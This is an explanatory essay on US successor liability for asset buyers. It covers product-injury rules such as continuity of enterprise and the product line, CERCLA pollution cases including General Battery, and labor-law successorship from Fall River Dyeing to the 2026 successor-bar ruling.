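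Chief Judge Coffin held that a jury could treat the new company as a continuation of the old one. The exclusion clause settled whether the buyer or the estate would bear the cost, but it could not take away the rights of outsiders whom nobody had told about the sale. He also reasoned that a company acts only through its people, so if the same employees keep making the same products in the same plant under the same supervision, a change of shareholders should not by itself decide whether anyone pays for their negligence. That argument is strong where the old employees have become the new owners, as most of them had here. However, Coffin had no specific guidance from New Hampshire's courts on the point.

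The Supreme Court of Michigan went further in *Turner v. Bituminous Cas. Co* (1976), where the buyer was unrelated to the seller. Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press in July 1969. Five years earlier, Harris Intertype had paid $6.38 million in cash for the business of the press's maker, T. W. & C. B. Sheridan. The old company renamed itself Nadirehs, Sheridan spelled backwards, on the day that people acting for Harris registered a new company under the old name. Nadirehs dissolved eight days later. Harris argued that it had an honest reason for keeping the name, because it could not acquire the goodwill unless the public saw continuity. Justice Williams observed that this was a cogent case for continuity.

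Under *Turner*, as the Michigan Supreme Court's *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co* (1999) restates it, an injured person must prove three things:

- The seller's management, staff, premises, assets and general operations continue under the buyer.
- The seller stops trading, liquidates and dissolves as soon as it legally and practically can.
- The buyer takes on the liabilities it needs to keep the business running without interruption.

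It also counts if the buyer presents itself to the world as the same business. The list is very close to the hallmarks of a de facto merger that Ohio's Supreme Court gave in the Welco case, except that the seller's shareholders need not receive any stake in the buyer, so a sale for cash can qualify. The product-line rule also drops the requirement of common ownership, but it differs from this rule in most other respects.

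| | Continuity of enterprise, as in Michigan | Product-line rule, as in California |
|---|---|---|
| Same managers, staff and premises | Required | Not required, but they help show that the buyer can judge the risk |
| Same product | Usual, as part of the same operations | Required |
| Buyer took on the seller's everyday liabilities | Required | Not required |
| No worthwhile claim against the seller | Required | Required, and the buyer must have helped bring this about |
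| Claims covered | Product injuries, including those caused by negligence | Strict liability only |

A buyer that moved ladder production to another state and hired new workers might avoid liability in Michigan but not in California. A buyer that kept the workers and the factory but switched to making scaffolding would have a better chance of avoiding liability in California than in Michigan.

In *Foster*, the justices disagreed about the purpose of the Michigan test. A machine built in 1943 had caught a worker's hair and torn off her scalp. She settled for $500,000 with a former owner of the business that was still active, then pursued her claim against the current owner. The majority rejected that claim because it understood *Turner* as a way to give injured people a source of compensation, and she already had one. Justice Brickley dissented because he thought *Turner* was meant to establish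 whether the defendant was essentially the same enterprise that had designed the machine, which didn't depend on whether someone else had paid.

The majority treated the buyer as a new debtor who pays because the old one cannot, while Brickley treated it as the old debtor under another legal form. His view fits the language of "continuity" better, but the majority's explains why *Turner* required the seller to disappear. If the business were still the same debtor after the sale, it should not matter that the seller still had money.

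### Negligence, and New York's refusal

California has kept the *Ray* rule narrow. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (California Court of Appeal, 1999), a landslide had damaged two buildings in an apartment complex, and the owner blamed the engineers who had certified the ground. The owner sued a firm that had since bought all the engineers' assets, including their goodwill, and hired their shareholders and the rest of their staff. The trial judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide in the owner's favour on each of the three reasons in *Ray*. The owner still lost because it was suing for negligence rather than under strict liability.

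It is a little odd that the buyer of a company may have to pay for a defect the seller could not have prevented, but not for the seller's carelessness. The appeal judges conceded that the distinction made little difference in many respects. They based their decision instead on the original ruling's careful limits and on the need for predictable rules when companies are sold. A better defence, in theory, is that strict liability is largely about spreading costs, which a successor can do, while negligence is about fault, and the successor was not at fault.

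New York rejected the product-line rule in *Semenetz*. In May 1998 an Alabama company, S & W Edger Works, sold a band sawmill to a family lumber business in New York. In July 1999 a child, Sean Semenetz, caught his hand in the sawmill's chain and lost parts of several fingers. Fifteen months later, Edger Works sold most of its assets for $300,000 to another Alabama company, which declined in the contract to take on its liabilities. The buyer made sawmills at the same plant with at least some of the same workers, and advertised that it had opened in 1990, the year Edger Works began selling its products.

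Judge Read rejected the three reasons in *Ray* and also warned that inherited claims could wipe out small manufacturers. Buyers would stay away, and owners would break up working businesses instead of selling them whole. She also thought the rule defeated a purpose of strict liability, making manufacturers build safer products. The buyer had not put the sawmill on the market and had never been able to remove the danger. Coffin had argued in *Cyr* that only the successor can improve the product. This is true of future sawmills, but improving them does not make one already in use safer.

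*Semenetz* was a weak test of the product-line rule, however. Sean was injured before the sale, and the seller still existed under a new name, Sherling & Walden, which his mother was also suing. In a footnote to *Ray*, the Supreme Court of California had distinguished a similar case in which the victim could have sued a functioning manufacturer for nearly three years before it sold its business, so Sean might well have lost in California too. But the New York Court of Appeals did not base its decision on those facts, so someone in Ray's position would also lose in New York.

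### How many states follow each rule

Most states, like New York, reject the product-line rule. Seven are usually counted as following it: California, Connecticut, Mississippi, New Jersey, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application* (2025) still describes the rule as a minority view, but says it matters in asbestos litigation because California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington all have many such cases.

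Roughly four to seven states follow the continuity-of-enterprise rule, depending on who is counting. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, listed Alabama, Michigan and New Hampshire, and found that 22 states had rejected both this rule and the product-line rule. The legal scholar Richard Cupp would have added Mississippi, Ohio and South Carolina. Alaska's Supreme Court adopted continuity of enterprise in *Savage Arms v. Western Auto Supply* (2001), after a defective rifle injured a boy during target practice. The court took seriously the concern that the two rules would cause businesses to be broken up, but found no evidence that either had increased liquidations. A 2003 bill by Representative Norman Rokeberg in the Alaska State Legislature would have reversed the ruling for later sales.

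### The successor's own duty to warn

The American Law Institute sided with the majority in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Section 12 makes a buyer of assets liable for the seller's defective products only under the four traditional exceptions. Section 13 separately makes the buyer liable for its own failure to warn people about a danger in products the seller sold.

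The Supreme Court of Utah adopted both sections in *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007). Timothy and Debra Tabor had bought an American Harvest food dehydrator in spring 1996, not knowing that a federal agency had announced a recall the previous August because the heating element could start a fire. In April 1997 a subsidiary of Metal Ware bought the dehydrator line, refused to take on any product liability, and went on making dehydrators under the same name. A fire destroyed the Tabors' house in November 1998. The court refused to hold Metal Ware liable for American Harvest's defect, but held that it might have had to warn the Tabors.

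Under section 13, a successor has a duty to warn only if it has a relationship with the seller's customers that could benefit it economically, such as an agreement to maintain or repair the product. It must also know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people in danger, reasonably assume they don't know of the risk, and reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. The Supreme Court of Utah added that warning shops is not enough if the successor has a reasonable way to reach users themselves.

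The duty to warn avoids one of the strongest objections to the product-line rule. Although a company that buys a product line cannot redesign what the seller already sold, it can write to the owners, and it is at fault if it doesn't. The duty applies whether or not the seller still exists, and refusing the seller's liabilities in the purchase contract is no defence.

The duty is limited. In *Foster* the Michigan Supreme Court accepted a similar duty but held that the machine company did not owe it. The company had the original maker's customer lists, and its business card was on the employer's premises. But it had never serviced the machine, and there was no adequate proof that it knew of the defect. In the Tabors' case, a federal judge had also already found no proof that the missing warning caused their loss.

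Ray would probably have lost under section 13. The new Alad sold ladders but apparently had no agreement to inspect or repair the university's old one. Ray would have had to prove that the company knew, or should have known, that the old model was dangerous, and that it could have traced this ladder to the university's laundry room in the seven months before he climbed it.

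## United States v. General Battery: old pollution and the test of substantial continuity

Herbert Ray fell from his ladder less than nine months after the old Alad sold its business, but claims over polluted land can take decades to appear. By then, the company that dumped the waste has often dissolved. In *United States v. General Battery*, decided in 2005, the government wanted a battery maker to pay for waste that another company had dumped before 1966.

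The claim arose under CERCLA, a 1980 federal statute that lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up hazardous waste and recover the cost from those responsible, including past owners of the site and companies that sent waste there. CCLR's *Understanding CERCLA Liability* (2026) describes this liability as strict, retroactive, and joint and several. A company can therefore owe the whole cleanup bill even if it was careful, its conduct was legal at the time, and others polluted the same land.

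CERCLA covers corporations but contains no rule about companies that buy a polluter's business. The federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree that some successors must pay, but have disagreed about which ones and whether the test should come from federal or state law.

### The battery plant in Hamburg

From the 1930s until 1966, Price Battery made lead-acid batteries in Hamburg, Pennsylvania. Its workers split open used batteries to recover the lead plates, then dumped the casings, with lead still on them, in and around the town, according to the Department of Justice's 2006 brief in *Exide Techs. v. United States*. The EPA found two of the dumps in 1992 and three more later. It removed contaminated soil and capped some of the ground.

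The company's only shareholder, William F. Price Sr., had sold the business to General Battery, a larger public company, in February 1966. According to the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. General Battery Corporation, Inc* (2005), he received $2.95 million in cash, a seat on the board and 100,000 General Battery shares, which were worth about $1 million and made up 4.537% of its stock. A nonprofit development organization bought the factory separately for $1.8 million and leased it to General Battery, which got the deed for $1 in 1978.

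General Battery ran the plant much as before. It kept the superintendent, middle managers, union workforce and sales staff, and made the same batteries. It took over Price Battery's contracts and every liability on its balance sheet. Price Battery renamed itself Price Investment Company, held $150,000 in cash while auditors checked the purchase price, and filed to dissolve a year after the sale.

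In 2000 General Battery merged with Exide, which accepted that it had taken on General Battery's liabilities. The only dispute was whether General Battery had taken on Price Battery's. After losing that dispute in the trial court, Exide agreed that the cleanup had so far cost $6,475,529.20. Without adjusting for inflation, that was more than Price had received for the entire business in 1966.

### Why 4.5% was enough

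The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania, held that the 1966 purchase was a de facto merger, so Exide had to pay. Chief Judge Scirica easily found most of the hallmarks of one. Exide pointed out that the old company had existed for more than a year after the sale, but that company had done no business during that time. Scirica acknowledged that it was a closer question whether the seller's owner had become an owner of the buyer.

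Exide argued that Price had received mostly cash and only a small percentage of the buyer. Scirica replied that the test requires some continuity of ownership, not identical owners. In the usual formula, the seller's shareholders must become a "constituent part" of the buyer. He took this to mean that they must keep some interest in the assets they sold, because the test is meant to identify owners who free a business of its liabilities and continue to profit from it. He found no fixed minimum stake. Courts had accepted 12.5%, 2.27% and even less than 1%, although an Illinois court had rejected 0.00037%. Price's holding was also close to those of General Battery's two co-founders, who had 5.12% and 4.44% and sat on the board with him.

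The comparison with the founders is good evidence that Price had a real position in the new company. It is harder to see why his stake should make the company owe the whole bill. Other people owned more than 95% of General Battery, so they would have borne nearly all the cost. The court also did not discuss whether Price or his heirs still held any shares when the EPA arrived in Hamburg. If General Battery had paid the last million in cash too, the government would probably have lost.

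Exide also objected that imposing liability so long after the sale defeated the parties' expectations. Scirica answered that the de facto merger rule could hardly surprise sophisticated companies dealing under Pennsylvania law, and that Congress had meant CERCLA to upset expectations. The first answer is only partly convincing. General Battery could have known in 1966 that it might owe Price Battery's debts, but not that a statute passed fourteen years later would create liability for old battery casings.

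### Eight signs of the same business

The trial judge's second reason for making Exide pay was the substantial-continuity test, another name for the continuity-of-enterprise approach that courts had applied to product injuries in *Cyr* and *Turner*. According to the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Elf Atochem North America v. United States* (1995), a court first applied this test under CERCLA in a case about a family firm in North Carolina.

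The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Carolina Transformer Company* (1992) concerned a firm that repaired used electrical transformers on a swampy five-acre site near Fayetteville. Oil containing PCBs, a group of chemicals that can cause cancer, spilled onto the ground, and in 1978 the state found signs of PCBs in nearby wells. The following year Kenneth Strother, a director of Carolina Transformer and the son of its sole shareholder, Dewey Strother, helped set up a second company, FayTranCo. On 9 January 1984 the state fined Carolina Transformer $35,000. Eleven days later the firm transferred its vehicles, shop equipment and surplus copper to FayTranCo, and by the end of the year it had little left except the polluted site.

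Kenneth and his sister owned FayTranCo, and their father held no shares in it. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the new company would therefore have escaped liability under the traditional mere-continuation test. The court instead compared the two businesses on eight points.

| Factor | What the court found about FayTranCo |
|---|---|
| Same employees | Most of them, in the same jobs, with the same pay and accrued leave |
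| Same supervisors | Most of them; Kenneth was president of both companies for a time |
| Same premises | No, it had a new building on another road |
| Same product | Nearly; it came to build new transformers instead of rebuilding old ones |
| Same name | No |
| Same assets | Everything except the polluted land and its buildings |
| Same general operations | Sales staff called on the same customers |
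| Presented itself as the same business | Customers who owed money received notice that Carolina Transformer was changing its name to FayTranCo |

None of the eight factors concerns ownership, and a successor need not meet all of them. The judges treated the new building as part of an attempt to leave the contaminated land. They also weighed signs that the family was trying to avoid the bill while keeping the business. Dewey Strother collected $60,000 a year in rent from FayTranCo, could write checks on its account, and had an office there with a large window for watching the shop floor.

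FayTranCo replied that it ran a clean operation and had left behind the salvage work that caused the pollution. The judges thought accepting this argument would let any company shed its environmental liabilities by splitting off the dirty part of its business. They upheld an award of about $3.9 million against the company and both Strothers, three-quarters of it punitive damages for ignoring an EPA cleanup order.

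The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, adopted the same test in 1996. Its judges explained in a follow-up opinion, *B.F. Goodrich v. John Betkoski* (1997), that the traditional rule was "inflexible and easily evaded" and would defeat CERCLA's goals.

### How Bestfoods undercut the test

A year later, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about parent companies that left this reasoning with little support. A subsidiary of Bestfoods had run a chemical plant in Michigan until 1972. The trial judge had held Bestfoods liable because it chose the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with its own officials.

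In *U.S. v. Bestfoods*, Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that approach. A parent company ordinarily owes its subsidiary's debts only if it has misused the corporate form, and Congress must address such a basic rule directly if it wants to change it. CERCLA does not address it, a silence the Court called "audible". A parent can still be liable for its own actions in running a polluting plant.

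Companies that had bought polluters' assets could now argue that CERCLA had not changed the ordinary rules for them either. In *Corporate Successor Liability Law Under CERCLA*, published that October, Slaughter (2003) called such arguments misplaced and contrary to the statute's broad aims, but the Second Circuit accepted them in December.

The case concerned Serv-All, a uniform-rental company on Long Island that sent drums of dry-cleaning solvent to a landfill in Islip in 1978. Ten years later it sold its customer contracts, trucks and name for about $2.2 million in cash and dissolved. The buyer, which later merged into National Service Industries, wanted customers to notice as little as possible, so it kept Serv-All's telephone number, the name on the trucks and all but one of the drivers. It did, however, wash the uniforms in water instead of solvent. New York State cleaned up the landfill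 and sued over the cost, which came to more than $12 million with interest.

The trial judge made National Service Industries pay because the business had continued with so little change. In the Second Circuit's *State of New York v. National Services Industries, Inc* (2003), Chief Judge Walker set that judgment aside. He read *Bestfoods* to mean that courts must apply common-law rules under CERCLA rather than create special ones. Substantial continuity did not qualify as a common-law rule because only a handful of states had adopted it. It was well established in federal labor law, but judges had developed it there to serve a different statute.

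Judge Leval agreed, but added that the trial judge had misunderstood the test. In his view, continuity had never been enough by itself, and courts had also required some sign that the sale would defeat CERCLA's purpose. The Strothers, for example, had moved their business to escape a cleanup bill. By contrast, the waste-oil company in *Mexico Feed* (1992) had bought a competitor for a fair price and carried on its business without knowing that some of the tanks it acquired had once leaked. Another appeals court had refused to hold the company liable.

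Leval worried about buyers who acted in good faith. Someone who paid $1 million for a business could find that it came with $5 million or $10 million in cleanup costs. Careful investigation might not reveal the problem, because illegal dumpers often work at night and keep no records. Insurance would add to the cost of every purchase and might not cover the whole cleanup.

His account explains the results of the earlier cases better than the eight factors do, although the Fourth Circuit had listed an attempt to avoid liability as an additional consideration, not a requirement. If he was right, abandoning the test made less difference than it seems. A family like the Strothers could still face a fraudulent-transfer claim, or a court might treat the father as an undisclosed owner, as a Pennsylvania court did in *Lavelle*. The change mainly benefits cash buyers with no connection to the seller.

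New York tried again, arguing that the Serv-All purchase was a de facto merger. The Second Circuit rejected that argument in *The State of New York v. National Service Industries, Inc.* (2006), in an opinion by then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor. Both sides agreed that the sale met every part of the test except continuity of ownership. Serv-All's owners had taken cash, promised not to compete for seven years and kept no interest in the business.

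The state argued that New York's courts might find a merger without a common owner when the claim did not rest on a contract. Nevada's highest court had recently taken that view. Sotomayor thought New York's highest court would not, because it had just rejected the product-line rule in *Semenetz*. But she left open whether some continuing benefit short of shares might be enough. She mentioned a New Hampshire case in which the buyer had to pay the seller's president $60,000 a year as a consultant, the same amount that Dewey Strother collected in rent.

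### One federal rule or fifty state rules

By 2005 the Third Circuit had also rejected substantial continuity, but it still had to decide whether state or federal law supplied the de facto merger test. Scirica wanted a single federal rule, based on the law of most states. CERCLA creates a federal claim that applies nationwide, he reasoned, so "successor" should have one meaning everywhere, as "employee" does in federal disability law. State laws differed on the points that mattered in Hamburg, such as whether a mix of cash and shares was enough and how small a stake could count, and which state's law applied was often unclear. A predictable rule would encourage settlements and make it easier to sell contaminated land for redevelopment.

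The First Circuit had given the main reply in *United States v. Davis* (2001). In that case, a polluter's successor, Black & Decker, wanted the eight-factor test. It had acquired a company that once sold off a metal-forming business, and the test might have moved the liability to the buyer of that business. The judges applied Connecticut's narrower rule, and Black & Decker remained liable. According to the Second Circuit's later summary, they reasoned that courts should presume that state law fills the gaps in a detailed federal statute, and that nothing suggested Connecticut's law would frustrate CERCLA. The Ninth Circuit had added that no state was likely to rewrite its corporate law to attract polluters.

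Judge Rendell made a similar argument in her partial dissent in *General Battery*. She argued that state laws will always vary to some extent, so federal courts would never apply them if a wish for uniformity were enough to displace them. She agreed that Exide had to pay, but only because Pennsylvania law led to the same result.

The case for state law is stronger. Scirica's federal rule was whatever rule most states follow, and he admitted that this rule was "somewhat unsettled" on small shareholdings, so it gave buyers limited certainty. A uniform standard could even protect a polluter's successor that would have been liable under the law of a state with a broader rule, such as New Jersey. When Exide asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice defended the result but conceded that the choice of federal law was "arguably in tension" with the justices' earlier decisions.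 It argued that the choice had made no difference to Exide.

The appeals courts remain divided in 2026. The Third and Fourth Circuits have precedents for a federal rule, while the First and Sixth apply state law and the Ninth has leaned the same way. Sotomayor left the question open in 2006, but the Second Circuit later held, in a case about people who inherit from a polluter, that its precedents required it to look to state law. Cooper and Albanese, lawyers at DLA Piper, wrote in 2024 that the Supreme Court had given no definitive guidance. Hudson's *Inheriting the Mess* (2026) examines how CERCLA successor liability affects asset purchases.

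Courts agree more about substantial continuity, which the First, Second, Third and Ninth Circuits have rejected under CERCLA. The Fourth Circuit adopted it six years before *Bestfoods*, so a buyer there would now have a good argument against it.

The amounts at stake may grow, because on 18 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an EPA rule adding two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, to CERCLA's list of hazardous substances. But Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026) explains that the listing does not by itself make any company liable.

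## Fall River Dyeing and the EU transfer directive: duties to workers when the employer changes

Several federal appeals courts have refused to use the substantial continuity test to decide who pays for old pollution. The test is settled in labor law, where the leading case concerns a textile plant in Fall River, Massachusetts.

Fall River Dyeing concerned the duty to bargain under the National Labor Relations Act, which requires an employer to negotiate pay and conditions with a union that most workers in a group have chosen. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the union elections and decides complaints. If the two sides reach a deal, they sign a collective agreement that covers the whole group. A company that later takes over the work has not signed that agreement, but it may employ many of the same people.

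### A dye works closes and reopens

Sterlingwale had dyed and finished cloth in Fall River for more than 30 years when it laid off its production workers, over 150 people, in February 1982. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987), the company kept a small crew to ship the last orders and maintain the machines while its president looked for a partner to revive the business. The collective agreement expired in April. The search had failed by late summer, and Sterlingwale closed permanently.

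Herbert Chace and Arthur Friedman then formed a new company, Fall River Dyeing. Chace had worked for Sterlingwale for 27 years and had run its sales. Friedman was president of Marcamy, one of Sterlingwale's major customers. Through Marcamy they bought the plant and machinery from Sterlingwale's secured creditors, and they bought some of its leftover stock at auction. They did not buy the Sterlingwale name or take on its debts.

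The new company began hiring in September through advertisements in a local newspaper. Eleven of its 12 supervisors had worked for Sterlingwale. On 19 October the union that had represented Sterlingwale's workers for almost 30 years asked the new company to recognize it and start bargaining. The company replied that the request had "no legal basis". It went on hiring, and the share of former Sterlingwale workers fell.

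| Date | Employees | Formerly at Sterlingwale |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982, when the union wrote | 21 | 18 |
| Mid-January 1983, one full shift | 55 | 36 |
| Mid-April 1983, two full shifts | 107 | 52 or 53 |

Fall River had to bargain with the union only if it was carrying on the old business and a majority of its workers had come from there. Workers from the old business were a majority in January, but by April they were one or two short of one.

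### Continuity as the workers see it

The NLRB decides whether the business is the same by looking at its jobs, working conditions, supervisors, production process, products and customers. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, emphasized whether the workers who stay would see their jobs as "essentially unaltered." At Fall River they used the same machines in the same building, mostly under the same supervisors. Sterlingwale had made most of its money by buying cloth, dyeing it and selling it, whereas the new company only dyed cloth that belonged to its customers. That change mattered to the sales staff and the bank, but it didn't alter the work at the machines.

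The workers' viewpoint counts because the statute is meant to keep industrial peace. Workers who return to their old jobs without their union may strike, whoever owns the business. A polluted landfill poses no comparable risk, which helps explain why a court might accept substantial continuity in labor cases but reject it in pollution cases.

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the break between the companies was complete. Sterlingwale had stopped normal production in February, and the new company didn't start until November. In his view, the workers had no reason to expect a company that did not yet exist to revive a failed business, and a newspaper advertisement hardly suggested that they were getting their old jobs back. He also thought the new company had won its customers through its own marketing. That is hard to accept, because one of its most important customers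 was Marcamy, whose president also ran the new company.

Blackmun treated the gap as one factor, which mattered only if other things had changed too. It may also have felt shorter than it was, since the small crew stayed on and Sterlingwale's president spent the summer looking for someone to rescue the business. This reasoning is fair on how similar the jobs were, but less convincing on what anyone expected in March 1982.

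### When to count the workers

The majority accepted the NLRB's choice of January as the date for the count. Under the NLRB's "substantial and representative complement" rule, the count happens once the new employer has filled most kinds of job and reached roughly normal production. The NLRB also considers how large the workforce already is, how soon it will grow substantially, and how certain that growth is. By mid-January the company had hired more than half the people it would eventually employ, in nearly every type of job.

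Counting earlier would leave out too many workers not yet hired, while counting later would leave the existing workers without a union for longer. Blackmun also doubted that employers could easily say when they had finished hiring, because new businesses tend to be optimistic.

The union's letter had arrived three months early, but under the "continuing demand" rule it stayed in force until January. The union therefore did not have to keep sending letters in the hope that one would arrive on the right day. The union had no way to know the company's hiring plans, and the company only had to remember that it had received a letter.

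Powell's objection to the January count is stronger than his objection to the finding of continuity. The company had planned from the start to run two shifts by the end of March or April, and it roughly kept to that schedule. The second shift had already begun limited work in January. Waiting three months would have allowed a count of the full workforce instead of an estimate. The company had to bargain, without an election, with a union that more than half of its eventual workforce had never belonged to.

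The count measures support only indirectly, since it rests on the assumption that people who worked under a union still want it. Some of the workers, however, blamed this union for failing to secure health insurance and other benefits from Sterlingwale. Blackmun defended the assumption by arguing that a union is especially weak during a change of employer, and that a company could otherwise reorganize to get rid of it. Shortly before the NLRB hearing in May 1983, employees signed petitions against the union. The Court gave the petitions no weight because the company's refusal to bargain had helped produce them. One worker testified that people signed because they feared the case would delay a pay rise.

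### The steel mill that failed the test

In 1995 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found no continuity at a steel mill in Claymont, Delaware, although most of the new workforce had worked there before. *CitiSteel USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (FindLaw) describes a much longer and more hopeless closure than Fall River's. Phoenix Steel stopped production in January 1987. The local union's president organized job-search workshops for members and then took a job in another state, and the union closed its hall. An investor from Hong Kong agreed to buy the mill for $13 million, but the sale drew national-security objections because a Chinese state company was backing him. Delaware's legislature also had to amend a coastal protection law before the mill could reopen.

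The Chinese company's new subsidiary, CitiSteel, spent $25 million on the plant. It made a few types of steel in bulk, whereas Phoenix had made many special steels in small batches. CitiSteel cut 134 job classifications to about 25, trained workers to do one another's jobs, and gave them tasks that supervisors had done. Production resumed in February 1989 after a two-year break, and by April the mill had 124 production and maintenance workers.

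The NLRB ordered CitiSteel to bargain, finding that the workers' essential jobs had not changed much. The D.C. Circuit set the order aside because the workers' own testimony suggested that their jobs had changed. One had quit partly because he had more tasks than before, and different ones. The judges also gave weight to the gap in operations, as Blackmun's opinion in Fall River allowed when there were other signs of a break between the old business and the new one.

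The union's closed hall and departed president weakened its own case, because they were good evidence that nobody expected the mill to reopen. This is uncomfortable, because it means a union that is honest with its members about a plant's closure weakens its claim if the plant reopens. But the result follows from a test based on what workers could reasonably expect.

### Different duties pass on different terms

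A company may have to bargain with its predecessor's union without having to honor its predecessor's contract. The Supreme Court distinguished these duties in four cases before Fall River Dyeing.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964) concerned a duty to arbitrate, or let a private decision-maker settle a dispute. Interscience, a publisher with about 80 employees, merged into the much larger Wiley in October 1961. Interscience's collective agreement provided for arbitration and had four months left to run. The union wanted an arbitrator to decide whether Wiley had to respect the Interscience workers' seniority, severance pay and pension contributions. Wiley said the agreement had ended with the merger. Justice John Marshall Harlan II held that the duty to arbitrate could survive, because a collective agreement is more like a code for a workplace than an ordinary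 contract and because workers rarely have any say in a merger. The duty required "substantial continuity of identity in the business enterprise", and this condition was met because the whole Interscience workforce had transferred to Wiley.

The arbitrator had to decide how much else of the agreement survived. He later held that it bound Wiley while the Interscience operation ran as a separate unit, but not after Wiley closed the old plant and merged the staff into its own.

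The U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Burns Security Services* (1972) concerned guards at a Lockheed aircraft plant in California. Their employer, Wackenhut, signed a three-year agreement with their union in April 1967 and lost the Lockheed contract to a competitor, Burns, two months later. Burns started with 42 guards, 27 of whom had worked for Wackenhut. The Court held by five votes to four that Burns had to bargain with the union, but unanimously that it did not have to keep the old agreement.

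Justice Byron White gave two reasons for this. The statute leaves the terms of a deal to the two sides, so the NLRB cannot impose terms that one of them never accepted. The old terms may also suit the new parties badly. Someone rescuing a failing business may need to change the jobs and the staffing, while a union that made concessions to a weak employer may not want to extend them to a rich one. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on the duty to bargain, objected that nothing had passed from Wackenhut to Burns, since the two were rivals and Burns had bought none of Wackenhut's property. He would have imposed the duty only if the new employer had taken over some of the assets that workers expected the old one to use to perform its contract with them.

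White left one exception to the new employer's freedom to set its opening terms. If it is "perfectly clear" that the employer plans to keep all the workers, the employer may have to consult the union first. How broadly to read those words is still disputed. In *Who Mugged the Ordinary Successor Employer?*, Jacob (2021) argued that the NLRB and the courts had departed from Supreme Court precedent for more than 40 years.

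### Notice, price and a fired driver

A buyer can inherit a duty to remedy its predecessor's illegal treatment of a worker if the buyer knew about that treatment. Golden State Bottling, a soft-drink company, fired its leading driver-salesman, Kenneth Baker, in August 1963 because of his union activities. The NLRB ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. In January 1968, with the order still unfulfilled, Golden State sold the business to All American Beverages, an unconnected company that ran it much as before.

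In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the buyer, All American, had to reinstate Baker and that both companies were liable for his lost pay. Justice William Brennan reasoned that the remaining workers might see a failure to reinstate him as a continuation of the old policy. They might strike over it or be frightened away from the union, which would benefit the buyer.

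This was fair to All American because it had notice of the order. A buyer that knows of an outstanding order can pay less for the business or insist that the seller promise to cover the cost, and All American had obtained that promise from Golden State. Buyers' complaint about retroactive prices under the product-line rule therefore has little force here.

A notice requirement also gives a buyer a reason not to ask about pending claims, or to deny knowing the answers. All American denied knowing about Baker. But the sale was conditional on a Golden State manager, Eugene Schilling, staying on to run the business, and Schilling had fired Baker. The hearing examiner did not believe the sellers' testimony that they had kept quiet about the case, and he held All American's failure to call its negotiators as witnesses against it. The Supreme Court accepted the finding of notice. Notice can therefore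 be proved by circumstantial evidence, which limits how much a buyer can gain by not asking.

### Nine workers out of 53

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Howard Johnson Co. v. Hotel Employees* (1974) showed how a new employer could avoid most of these duties. The Grissom family and their companies ran a restaurant and a motor lodge in Belleville, Michigan, under Howard Johnson franchises. Their collective agreements provided for arbitration and stated that they would bind any purchaser. Howard Johnson refused in writing to accept the agreements, then took over both businesses in July 1972. The Grissoms had employed 53 people. Howard Johnson opened with 45 employees, including nine former Grissom workers but none of the Grissoms' supervisors.

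The union wanted an arbitrator to order Howard Johnson to employ the rest of the Grissoms' workers. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that the company did not have to arbitrate, because continuity in the business had to include continuity in the workforce, and there was almost none. The workers could claim against the Grissoms, who still existed, received rent from the premises, and had agreed to arbitrate their own liability. The clause meant to bind purchasers could not bind a company that had never accepted it, though the union might have asked a court to stop the Grissoms from selling in breach of it.

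Justice William O. Douglas, the lone dissenter, quoted the lower court in calling this reasoning "bootstrap". Under that reasoning, Howard Johnson was not a successor because it had not hired the workers, and it did not have to hire them because it was not a successor. The restaurant still served the same food to the same public under the same name. Marshall replied that *Burns* had already settled that a new employer may choose its own staff. The employer may not reject people for belonging to the union, but a union has to prove that motive, and nobody alleged it in Belleville.

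Marshall also warned against asking whether a company is a "successor" in the abstract, since it may be one for some purposes and not for others. He suggested starting with the particular duty, then weighing the interests of the employer and the workers in light of the statute. His approach describes these four cases better than any single test of continuity.

### The successor bar in 2026

If a new employer has to bargain, it may later argue that the union has lost its majority. In 2011 the NLRB adopted a "successor bar", which protected the union from any challenge for up to a year. On 21 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit held in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* that the NLRB had no power to adopt the bar.

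A hospital in Guayama, Puerto Rico, had hired a majority of its predecessor's unionized workers and recognized their union. The National Law Review reports that over the next five months the hospital received evidence that most workers in each unit no longer wanted the union, and it stopped bargaining. The NLRB applied its successor bar and ordered the hospital to resume. The D.C. Circuit at first upheld the order. Dinsmore's *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Rejects NLRB's Successor Bar Doctrine* explains that the Supreme Court then told the judges to reconsider, because it had abandoned the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The D.C. Circuit then rejected the bar 2–1, and Judge Neomi Rao wrote for the majority that it in effect suspended majority rule, according to HR Dive.

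The ruling leaves the duty to bargain in place and removes only the period in which evidence of lost support didn't count. The NLRB may keep applying the bar elsewhere in the country, but an employer that loses before the agency can generally choose to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The agency may also drop the bar on its own. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that it will start rethinking union-friendly precedents now that the Senate has confirmed a third Republican member.

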